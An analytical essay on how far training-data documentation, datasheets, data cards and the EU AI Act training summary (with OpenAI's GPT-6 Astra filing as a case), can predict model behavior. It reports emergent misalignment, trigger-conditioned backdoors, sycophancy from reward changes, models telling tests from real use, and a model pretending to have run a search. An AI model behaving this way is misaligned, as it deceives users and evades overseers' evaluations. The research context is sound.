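# Training data documentation and disclosure as evidence about a model's likely behavior

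## What it means to predict a model's behavior from a description of its training data

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text, called its training data. Developers describe that data in datasheets and data cards, in the technical reports that accompany a new model and, since August 2025, in a public summary that European Union law requires. A publisher may read these documents to find out whether a company used its books. People outside the company also use them to try to predict how the model will behave, including which subjects it can answer questions about, which prejudices its text will reflect, and whether it could help somebody build a weapon.

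Predicting a model's behavior from a description of its training data is an attractive idea because a model gets nearly everything it can do from data. But the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, says that how models acquire capabilities and behaviors is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Prediction is harder still for outsiders, who usually have only a few pages about the data, while developers have the data itself.

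### From corpus to assistant

Developers begin with a corpus, the collection of web pages, books, code and papers on which they will train the model. They remove duplicates and whatever they judge to be junk, and software splits the rest into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Researchers call the measure of error "loss". After trillions of predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and many opinions of the people who wrote the text. It can continue a document, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

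*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the size of each stage for a family of models whose entire training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and another used 50 or 100 billion to help the model handle long documents. Developers call such a middle stage midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually more specialized than pretraining and longer than post-training. The stages overlap in content, because the Olmo team deliberately included worked instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning in midtraining. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the model saw only raw web text before the last stage.

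Post-training turns the base model into a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The developers first fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller dataset) using ideal answers that humans or existing models wrote. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training software makes the higher-rated kind of answer more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the result. A list of text sources would therefore leave out much of what matters at this stage, because it would not include the scoring rule.

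One base model can also become several different assistants, and a description of its pretraining corpus would be the same for all of them. Ettinger and colleagues turned theirs into a version that reasons at length before it answers, a version that answers directly, and a set of experimental versions trained with rewards without first being trained on example answers.

### Where the inference can break

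To predict a model's behavior from a document about its training data, a reader has to make three inferences: from the document to the data, from the data to the trained model, and from the model to how it behaves in use. Any one of these can be wrong even if the other two are right.

Developers presented several language models as English-only, and for some years no one noticed that the training data included other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over the lines of six standard "English" corpora. Less than 1% of the text was in other languages, but in the larger corpora that amounted to as many as 406 million tokens. Even C4, a web corpus whose makers had filtered out non-English pages, contained plenty of non-English text. The models learned from this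 text. T5 beat a purpose-built multilingual model at labeling parts of speech in German and Portuguese, and RoBERTa performed better in languages that appeared more in its training data. The label "English" was accurate to within a percentage point, but it still misled anyone who wanted to know which languages the models could handle.

Stray foreign-language text does not fully explain cross-lingual competence, though. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) audits much cleaner single-language corpora. In samples of the English, French and Russian corpora, no more than 0.1% of lines were in another language, which for the largest French corpus means roughly one megabyte of English in a thousand. The paper judges this far too little to supply the cross-lingual competence it measured. Its corpora for smaller languages contained more foreign text, including about 2% of lines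 in the Swahili corpus. The English, French and Russian corpora were correctly labeled as single-language, but it would still have been wrong to infer from the label that models trained on them would lack cross-lingual competence.

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case in which a description of training data fails to predict a model's behavior. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who directs the research nonprofit TruthfulAI, describes how his team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers containing insecure code that the user had not asked for. The model then gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. The effect vanished when the team removed the security flaws from the data, and mostly vanished when they kept the flaws but had the user request them for a computer security class. A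 description such as "programming examples with vulnerabilities" fits both of the datasets with insecure code, even though they produced very different models.

Everyone in this case had access to the data. The team had asked people beforehand what they expected, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes these respondents as experts who found the result "highly unexpected". Evans adds that repeating the training on the same data produces somewhat different models, and that weaker models showed much less of the effect. AI models have not been much better than people at predicting behavior from training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave leading models samples of fine-tuning data and found that their forecasts of misbehavior were close to chance or modestly above it. Some datasets also change a model through patterns that no reader could spot.

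The same model can behave differently when its instructions change. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting antisemitic messages on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update that had put old instructions back into the text the model receives before each post. Among other things, they told it to reply like a human and not to fear offending people. The update was live for 16 hours. An article on the site of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes xAI as saying that the change was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI has an interest in a narrow explanation, but if its account is right, Grok had the same training data and parameters when it began praising Nazis as it had the day before. The training data may well explain why the model was able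 to write such posts, but nobody could have predicted from it that they would start on July 8.

### What there is to predict

"Behavior" covers at least four things, and they stand at different distances from the text.

Knowledge is the behavior most closely tied to the content of the training data. Whether a model can name the signatories of a minor treaty depends heavily on whether the corpus mentions them, which someone with the corpus can check. Social bias means differences in how a model describes or treats groups of people, such as giving a job application a lower rating when it has a woman's name on it. It may reflect statistical patterns across millions of documents, none of them objectionable alone. A hazardous capability is the ability to help with a dangerous task, such as growing a pathogen or breaking into a network. It requires both knowledge and the skill to combine facts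 and correct a user's mistakes, and a model may have learned that skill from harmless material.

A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model acts, as distinct from what it knows or can do. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry et al., 2026) calls this a "propensity" and gives sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and power-seeking as examples. Dispositions are probably harder to predict from a description of a corpus than knowledge or abilities are. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, OpenAI's early diagnosis was that a combination of changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. One of those changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

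Predictions can also be about the presence, direction or size of a property, from least to most demanding. A prediction of presence is about whether the model has the property at all, which a regulator needs to know if it wants to hold back any model able to help with a bioweapon. A prediction of direction is about how models compare, for instance whether a new model will flatter more than the last one did. A buyer choosing between two models needs this kind. A prediction of size is about how often or how strongly the model shows the property, which anyone estimating total harm across a hundred million users needs to know.

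A forecast can succeed at one grade of prediction, such as the direction of a change, and still fail at the next, such as the exact rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how OpenAI's models would misbehave after release by having each new model answer real conversations from its predecessor's users. They scored the forecasts on similar grades: whether a new type of misbehavior appeared that they had not listed, whether known types became more or less common, and at what rate they occurred. Among types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard test built from difficult prompts. But for one behavior, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run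 a search, they forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

Those forecasters had access to the finished model, whereas Hunter and colleagues set a task closer to reading a document. They fine-tuned three models toward one of 24 traits at a time and asked whether each of the other traits would increase, decrease or stay the same. The models themselves were right 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, was right 64% of the time.

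### How much a statement is worth

A document can be true, detailed and useless. What makes a statement evidence for a claim is that one would expect it more if the claim were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(statement, if the claim is true) ÷ P(statement, if the claim is false)

The odds one should give the claim afterwards are the odds one gave it beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio far above or below 1 changes them a lot.

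Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 models have some dangerous capability, so a model picked at random has a 20% chance of having it. A developer discloses that a model's training data "includes publicly available web text", which is true of 95% of models with the capability and 90% of those without it. The statement is therefore only about 1.06 times as likely to be true of a model with the capability (0.95 ÷ 0.90). It is true of 190 models with the capability and 720 without it, so the disclosure raises the reader's estimate only from 20% to about 21% (190 ÷ 910).

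Now suppose an auditor has searched a corpus and verified that it lacks the specialist texts on which the capability usually depends. Assume these texts are missing from the training data of 5% of models with the capability and 60% of models without it. The ratio of those rates is about 0.08. Ten capable models and 480 others remain, so the chance that the model has the capability drops to 2%. The chance is not zero because ten models developed the capability without those texts.

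The result in that example depends on the claim being verified. Suppose the disclosure is worded the same way but nobody checks it, and half of the developers whose corpora do contain the texts say they don't, through carelessness or dishonesty. The claim now accompanies 105 capable models and 640 others, so the chance that a model with the claim is capable falls only to 14%.

A ratio also applies only to a particular claim. A statement that 30% of a corpus is computer code might be strong evidence about a model's programming skill and nearly worthless as evidence about its tendency to flatter users, so calling a disclosure informative makes little sense without saying what it is informative about.

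### What disclosure adds to testing the model

Predicting a model's behavior from its training data matters less when outsiders can test the model directly, as they often can. Anyone with access to a released model can ask it about a treaty, for example, or send it job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. A successful demonstration establishes that the model has a capability, which no description of its training data can do. The value of disclosure therefore depends on what it adds to the test results.

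In the example, the ratio that matters is the one among models that have already passed a test. Suppose a test catches 180 of the 200 capable models and raises no false alarms. Of the 820 models that pass, 20 have the capability, a chance of 2.4%. If the test misses models at random, verifying that a model's training data lacks the relevant texts lowers this chance to 0.2%. But the misses may not be random, because a model that acquired the capability by an unusual route may also show it in unusual ways that a standard test would not detect. If all ten of the capable models without the texts are among the 20 the test missed, the chance falls only from 2.4% to 2.0%, and the audit adds little. The value of disclosure therefore depends on whether it misses different models from those the tests miss.

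Tests can fail in ways that evaluators know fairly well. For example, they give no information about subjects nobody thought to include. Before the flattering ChatGPT update, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good and a trial group of users liked the model, but none of the evaluations that informed the launch tracked sycophancy. Chan points out more generally, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post on the blog of the research organization GovAI, that real-world conditions vary too much for anyone to test them all.

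Tests can also miss rare behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a model can respond safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same limit: a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Jones and colleagues reduce this problem by extrapolating. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce the bad behavior, track how the highest of those probabilities grows as they add questions, and project the trend to as many as a thousand times more questions than they ran. This works for risks that grow smoothly with volume, but it is less clear that it would find a behavior with a specific trigger. Hunter and colleagues cite an experiment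 in which a model learned to write insecure code only when a certain cue was present, and then misbehaved more generally, but again only when the cue was present. A tester who does not know the cue would see only good behavior. Reading the training file can reveal the cue, but reading a paragraph about the file probably would not.

Models can also distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labeled between 98.9% and 100% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is, but its training data does not depend on whether it detects a test.

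Still, the value of disclosure depends on how much outsiders can learn from testing, which is improving and which they can increasingly do themselves. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of chat conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of OpenAI's private logs. The predicted rates of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using the private data. An outsider with access to a model can therefore get within a factor of two or three of the true rate for many kinds of misbehavior without knowing anything about the training data. Disclosure has its clearest advantage when outsiders can't test the model, for instance because the company keeps it to itself or hasn't trained it yet.

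Chan's post describes a method that could measure this advantage, though he designed it for another purpose. He proposes that developers predict test results before running the tests, so that a regulator can see how well they understand their model. He suggests comparing their accuracy with that of a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Giving a second group the training-data disclosure as well would show how much it improves predictions for each target and grade. Chan warns that people may be so uniformly bad at these predictions that individual scores are not very informative, though we would still learn something about the value of disclosure from that result.

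## Datasheets, data cards and developers' own reports

Outsiders who want to predict a model's behavior usually start with documents its developer published voluntarily. Some follow one of the standard formats that researchers proposed between 2018 and 2022. Others are technical reports, in which the developer decides what to describe.

### What the formats ask for

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement for text datasets, a description of the variety of language in the data and the people who wrote and labeled it. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) quotes them as saying that knowing these characteristics helps by "allowing reasoning about what the likely effects may be". Their approach depends on readers being able to work out those effects themselves.

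In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which covers datasets of every kind, Gebru and colleagues argued that a model is unlikely to perform well in a setting that its training data does not match. A datasheet is a list of questions for the dataset's maker. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists its seven headings: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (with cleaning and labeling), uses, distribution and maintenance.

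Most of what helps a forecaster is in a datasheet's composition and preprocessing sections, such as which groups appear in the data or which pages a filter removed. Questions about who funded a dataset, who may redistribute it and who will maintain it concern provenance and rights, which matter a great deal to a publisher but hardly help someone judge whether a model can write malware. Collection matters for both purposes, since consent is a question of rights but the place where a developer found photographs also affects who is in them. Under "uses", the dataset's maker has to offer a forecast of their own by answering questions such as "Are there any tasks for which the dataset should not be used?"

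*Data Cards* (Pushkarna et al., 2022) proposes a more compact summary, based on more than 20 cards already in use. A data card explains where the data came from, how people collected and annotated it, what it is for, and which decisions affected the performance of models. The last item is unusually useful for predicting a model's behavior, because the developer has seen the result of each decision, while an outsider reading about the data's composition has to guess the result.

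The model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a trained model. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) lists its main elements as intended use, the sensitive attributes the model can take into account, performance metrics, training data, evaluation data and limitations. Several of these come from testing the model, so a model card may help someone predict the model's behavior even if the description of the training data contributes nothing.

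### What developers write in them

The usefulness of a documentation format depends on the quality of the answers. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports a study in which 14 practitioners at a large technology company answered questions from the datasheet. The practitioners did not connect the questions with responsible AI, though that was the reason for asking them. They also had trouble providing the information that someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need.

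Many developers leave model and dataset cards blank. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 21,902 of the 55,280 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, had a card with any content in July 2022. For datasets, the figure was 1,925 of 6,758. An analysis of 32,000 model cards, cited in *RiskRAG* (2025), found a section on risks and limitations in 17% of them, and in 39% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models.

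Cards for popular models may now cover risks and limitations more often. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular models' cards. But this criterion is looser than requiring a section on risks and limitations, and the 18 cards were about twice as long as popular models' cards usually are.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that developers concentrate on a model's details, training data and intended use in their documentation, and neglect limitations and evaluation. Outsiders therefore get more information for predicting a model's behavior than for checking those predictions. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) found repetition and uneven detail even in 20 model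 cards and datasheets they had picked for quality.

### Whether readers foresee problems

Boyd used a datasheet to test Bender and Friedman's hypothesis. In July 2020 she gave 23 machine-learning practitioners, eight of them students, an assignment from an imaginary jewelry chain that wanted a model to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognize repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". Everyone received 171 photographs as a sample of the training data. Boyd had skewed the sample so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. She also gave 11 randomly chosen participants a datasheet, which acknowledged that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their publication. Participants thought aloud while they worked for about 25 minutes. Boyd waited until they had finished to ask whether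 they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical issue unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. Boyd had feared that people would ignore the datasheet, but ten of the 11 opened it, and four raised their first issue while reading it. Dry technical passages prompted some of these issues. One participant read that the makers had sampled the images randomly, wondered how representative they were, and then brought up the trouble image processing has with skin tones. Bender and Friedman had hoped for this kind of reasoning.

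The result is encouraging but weak. If the datasheet had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favor about 15% of the time. The gap also nearly disappears for biased training data, the issue closest to model behavior. By Boyd's tally, five people with a datasheet and four without one mentioned it unprompted. When she asked directly, all but one participant could name some issue, and that participant had a datasheet but hadn't read it. The datasheet seems mostly to have reminded engineers of concerns they already had, rather than taught them new ones.

 

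The study's design limits what it can show about outsiders. Both groups could look at the photographs, whereas an outsider usually has only the document. Nobody trained a model either, so there was no behavior to compare with the participants' worries. Participants who agreed that the data was skewed disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted the faces to match the store's customers, others wanted them to match the US population, and others wanted equal numbers from each group.

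Laypeople do much worse, even when they can see the data. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three experiments in which 769 people saw a prototype that classified facial expressions, along with images from its training data. In one condition, the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants noticed no bias until they saw the system make mistakes on Black faces. Black participants were more likely to notice the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Although participants saw the training images directly instead of relying on a document, most failed to infer from them how the model would behave.

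Other studies are less directly relevant. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias*, an experiment with 597 people, found that signs of racial diversity in the training data or among its labelers triggered a mental shortcut about representativeness. This suggests that some readers react to a cue without thinking through its consequences. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites work by Crisan and colleagues in which interactive model cards helped users understand a model's behavior, but model cards include test results. None of these experiments scored forecasts against a trained model's behavior, as Chan's method would.

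### What a headline description leaves out

Readers can also reason well from a description that leaves out important information. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues audited the web corpus C4 ("Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus"). They found text from unexpected sources, material from benchmarks used to test models, and filtering that had disproportionately removed text associated with minorities, according to *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026).

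Both findings would change a forecast of a model's behavior. Benchmark material in the training data can raise a model's test scores without making it more capable. Filtering that removes a group's writing may leave a model worse at understanding that group, even though the filter was meant to clean the corpus. A reader who knew only that C4 was cleaned web text would have had no reason to expect either effect.

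Broad labels also hide differences within a dataset. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audits 21 resources that developers use to train or test models on harmful content. It examines the 25 Hausa, Swahili and French portions separately, checking each description against the tables in the resource's own paper and, where possible, the released files.

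Their most striking case is XTREMESPEECH, a collection of abusive passages from several countries. Its makers recruited local fact-checkers as annotators and published a full data statement. Yet in the Kenyan portion, agreement between annotators was only 0.13, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The annotators sorted passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, and Onuoha and colleagues suspect that these categories did not match distinctions the annotators shared. It would be hard to predict which Kenyan posts a filter trained on those labels would flag.

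XTREMESPEECH reports its own low agreement figure. Only six of the 25 portions came with an agreement figure for the language in question. Agreement in the other 19 could be better or worse, so a reader who marked down XTREMESPEECH for low agreement would be penalizing it for disclosing it.

Another collection, UbuntuGuard, covers ten African languages and set a minimum acceptable score of 70 for its machine translations. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30 and the Hausa ones 66.37, but the release includes both. The paper for a third collection, TukaBench, reports 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release has 300. Both collections cover Hausa, but that is poor evidence that a model trained or tested on them will behave safely in Hausa. In one small test that the audit cites, with 14 prompts per language, refusal rates were about 90% in English and 40% in Hausa.

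### How much developers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of Stanford researchers, scores AI developers on what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and how the models are used. Islam and Zaman report that disclosure improved in the 2024 edition but declined again in the 2025 edition, with persistent gaps on data and computing power.

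Islam and Zaman then applied 24 of the 2025 criteria, all relevant to pretraining, to 41 entries from 17 model families. An entry is a release or a group of variants with shared documentation. ChatGPT scored the entries first, and both authors checked every score. The sample contains 27 open-weight entries and 14 open-data ones, so the results don't cover the leading closed models.

| Criterion | Open-weight entries meeting it (of 27) | Open-data entries meeting it (of 14) | All (of 41) |
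|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 | 37 |
| Methods of processing the data | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Five largest public sources | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Domain composition | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Language composition | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Named outside party with access to the data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Train-test overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly every developer gives the size of the corpus, which gives some indication of a model's general ability but not of the subjects it covers. Of the 37 entries that disclosed size adequately, only five also met the criterion for language or domain composition. An outsider can't tell how far a high score reflects memorization without knowing the train-test overlap, which is the share of test material that also appeared in the training data.

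The criteria are strict, so a developer can score zero on an item despite disclosing useful information about it. To get credit for overlap, a developer must report it for every capability test whose results it publishes. Meta described its method for Llama 3.1 but got no credit because it gave results only for key benchmarks. Meta also said that the training mix was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Those figures earned no credit for domain or language composition, although they are much more useful to a forecaster than no figures at all.

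The language criterion is too lenient for predicting a model's behavior. A developer meets it by listing every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, with its share and how it was identified. The non-English text that Blevins and Zettlemoyer found in "English" corpora fell below that threshold, so a compliant disclosure could have left it out.

The open-data entries have a different kind of gap. None of the 14 met the language criterion, but outsiders can obtain or rebuild the data. Someone with enough computing power could therefore measure the composition directly, which isn't possible for most open-weight models.

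### Why a steady score can hide lost information

The 24 criteria count equally, so a total score doesn't show which facts a developer disclosed. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two generations of the Allen Institute's open-data models, both scored 17. OLMo 3 gained credit for information about web crawling, domain composition and hardware, but lost credit for the computing power used in the final training run, who provided it, and any earlier models the new one depended on. This is probably an improvement for someone predicting what the model knows, since domain composition is more useful for that than the name of a computing provider. It might not be an improvement for someone worried about traits inherited from another model.

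Llama 1 scored 10, Llama 2 scored 6 and Llama 3.1 scored 8. For Llama 1, Meta published a breakdown by source: 67% from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), 15% from C4, 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 2.5% from arXiv and 2% from Stack Exchange. For Llama 2, it described only a new mix of publicly available sources. With Llama 3.1, Meta regained credit for explaining how it processed the data and for its hardware, but lost credit for language composition and for data from its own products. The score rose even though Meta did not bring back the breakdown by source. An outsider could estimate how much encyclopedic text Llama 1 was trained on from its table, but can't do the same from Llama 3.1's "general knowledge" category.

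Across 24 comparisons between successive releases, scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six entries. A score could fall even if the developer withdrew nothing, because Islam and Zaman credited a new model with older documentation only if the developer had said it still applied. Some developers may have kept the same data without saying so. An outsider cannot tell whether the data changed, so anyone who applied Llama 1's percentages to Llama 3.1 would be guessing.

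## What the EU training-data summary and California's law make developers disclose

The European Union and California both require AI developers to publish a description of their training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of tasks) on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. This applies to open-source models too. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, and developers of models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply.

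Every developer fills in the same form, from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). This should make models easier to compare than voluntary datasheets and technical reports do, because developers can't simply choose which questions to answer.

### Legal rights and trade secrets

The Commission gives several reasons for the summary. Copyright holders need to know whether a developer used their work, and people whose personal data ended up in a corpus need a way to enforce privacy law. Disclosing which models and user data went into training may also make markets more competitive. Two other reasons are more relevant to predicting a model's behavior. Companies that build products on the model could judge how diverse its training data is and take steps against discrimination, and researchers could assess the model's risks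 and limitations.

The first two reasons determined most of the form. The European Commission says it requires specific details only where people need them to exercise rights under EU law. It also had to protect trade secrets, so it does not require developers to disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources". This exemption matters more for predicting a model's behavior than any single field in the form, because two developers could use the same sources, one with 2% computer code and the other with 40%, and file nearly identical summaries.

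Developers have a serious argument for keeping their data mix secret. Any well-funded competitor can download the public web, but it can't easily copy what a developer has learned about which pages to keep and how much of each kind to use. Someone forecasting a model's behavior wants the same information. Meta's published breakdown for Llama 1 shows that a developer can sometimes tolerate disclosing the mix, though the company's decision to drop the breakdown for Llama 2 suggests that it came to see a disadvantage. A developer could also show the mix to an auditor in confidence, which would protect the secret but leave the public no better informed.

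### OpenAI's answers for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated September 2, the day before the model went on the European market. The table lists its main answers next to the Commission's questions.

| What the Commission asks for | What OpenAI answered |
|---|---|
| Amount of text, images, audio and video, each in one of three bands | Top band for all four: over 10 trillion tokens, 1 billion images, 1 million hours of audio and 1 million hours of video |
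| Latest date of data collection | "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026" |
| Languages | Multilingual, with "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of EU languages |
| Names of large public datasets | Common Crawl |
| Whether it licensed data commercially | Neither "yes" nor "no", but an added box marked "Other" and a note about partnerships |
| Private datasets from other third parties | Yes, covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
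| Crawlers and dates of crawling | GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Domain names that supplied the most scraped content | Categories of sites, without names |
| User data | "No" for interactions with the model, "yes" for other products, including ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data and the models that produced it | Yes, from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialized models |
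| Other sources | Data that OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals created |
| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" automated filters, keyword rules and classifiers |

**Size.** The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and the top band has no upper limit. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would fall in the same band as a corpus of 2 billion. The amount of data is some evidence of general ability, but few people would have expected a leading model in 2026 to use less than 10 trillion tokens, so OpenAI's answer hardly changes a forecast.

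The answers about dates allow a more specific prediction. OpenAI stopped crawling around May 2026 but collected some data as late as August, so the model may well know less about June and July than about the spring, unless it can search the web. The wording is still loose, because "some data" leaves open when OpenAI collected the rest.

**Languages.** The answer gives a reason to expect the model to work in Polish or Greek. It names only English and doesn't give each language's share of the data, so a Hausa speaker learns almost nothing about whether the model will work in Hausa.

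**Public datasets.** Developers must name a public dataset if it exceeds 3% of all the public data they used for that type of content. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it could leave unnamed a dataset of 300 billion tokens, three times the size of Olmo 3's main midtraining stage. A specialist collection of virology papers would fall far below the threshold.

OpenAI also said it used public datasets of images, audio and video, but named none. If that answer is complete, OpenAI must have used at least 34 datasets of each type, because 33 datasets at the 3% limit add up to only 99%. That is possible, but the answer may be incomplete. For text, OpenAI named Common Crawl without saying which editions it used. Most developers do the same, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The Lab, a research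 group at Trinity College Dublin, points out that without knowing the edition, nobody can look up which pages a developer used.

A forecaster could learn more about the training data's subject matter from the list of scraped sites than from any other field in the EU summary. The Commission asks for the names of the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content the developer scraped from them. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An outsider could visit the listed sites and see whether they included, say, biology preprints or forums about breaking into computers. But the list wouldn't show how much text came from each site or cover pages the developer got through Common Crawl.

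OpenAI instead listed kinds of sites, such as academic and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". A reader can infer that the model was trained on a lot of technical writing, but can't tell whether OpenAI included or excluded any particular field. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the sites it crawled.

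**User data.** OpenAI's two answers look contradictory, since people use ChatGPT and Codex to interact with its models. OpenAI may have taken "the AI model" to mean GPT-6 Astra itself, which was not yet on the market. The larger problem is that the Commission doesn't ask how developers use the data. A developer would answer "yes" whether it trained a model to imitate conversations or used customers' ratings as a reward, as OpenAI did before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

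The names of the older models that generated synthetic training data are probably the most useful disclosure for predicting a new model's dispositions. If GPT-5.6 wrote some of its successor's training examples, an outsider can test GPT-5.6 for habits the new model might have picked up. But OpenAI didn't say how much text each model wrote or what the text was for, so the names help outsiders choose what to test but don't support much of a prediction.

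**Illegal content.** The Commission lists child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and copyrighted material used without authorization as examples of what developers should remove. It doesn't ask about legal material that could be dangerous, such as a journal article on growing a virus, and it explicitly excludes choices about data that affect the model's capabilities. A developer who removed every such article could therefore give the same answer as one who kept them all. OpenAI says several times that it filtered data for "safety" but doesn't say what the filters removed.

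Readers might learn more from an omission in this field than from an answer. The AI Accountability Lab found that xAI's summary for Grok mentioned no measures to remove child sexual abuse material. Any developer would want credit for such measures, so the omission is some evidence that xAI had little to report, though carelessness could also explain it.

Even the whole form reveals little about a dangerous skill such as hacking. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The training summary mentions source code, technical documentation and synthetic coding examples, but developers of much weaker models could truthfully mention the same things.

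### What the form misses in post-training

The European Commission wants the summary to cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment, but reinforcement learning comes up only twice in the form. The form lists AI feedback as an example of synthetic data, and data that humans generate through reinforcement learning as an example of "other sources". The Commission doesn't ask which tasks a developer rewarded, how it scored the answers, or how much of the training consisted of such tasks. For example, the form has no obvious field for a developer to report that it had its model write programs and rewarded the ones that passed automatic tests.

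OpenAI said that it worked with professionals to create data representing "real-world knowledge work". This is a fair reason to expect improvement on office tasks, but we can't tell from it whether the scoring also rewarded flattery or answers that merely looked correct.

A summary may also fail to show changes in behavior between versions of a model. OpenAI says the summary's statements about types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission requires developers to update a summary when further training makes it out of date, normally every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. But a new scoring rule could change a model's behavior without changing any answer on the form.

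### Apertus, whose data outsiders can inspect

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, an open-data model released in July. The Institute selected the same top size band for text as OpenAI, but added that the total was 17 trillion tokens. It named and linked its main datasets, which include web pages in more than 1,000 languages, educational PDFs, legal documents and code. It also linked to a full list of its pretraining datasets and said it had emphasized law, medicine and science.

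The Apertus summary doesn't give each source's share of the training data, but readers can follow its links to count how much Swiss case law the model was trained on. Most of the summary's predictive value therefore comes from access to the data. A named dataset is still a much easier starting point than a phrase like "general web content".

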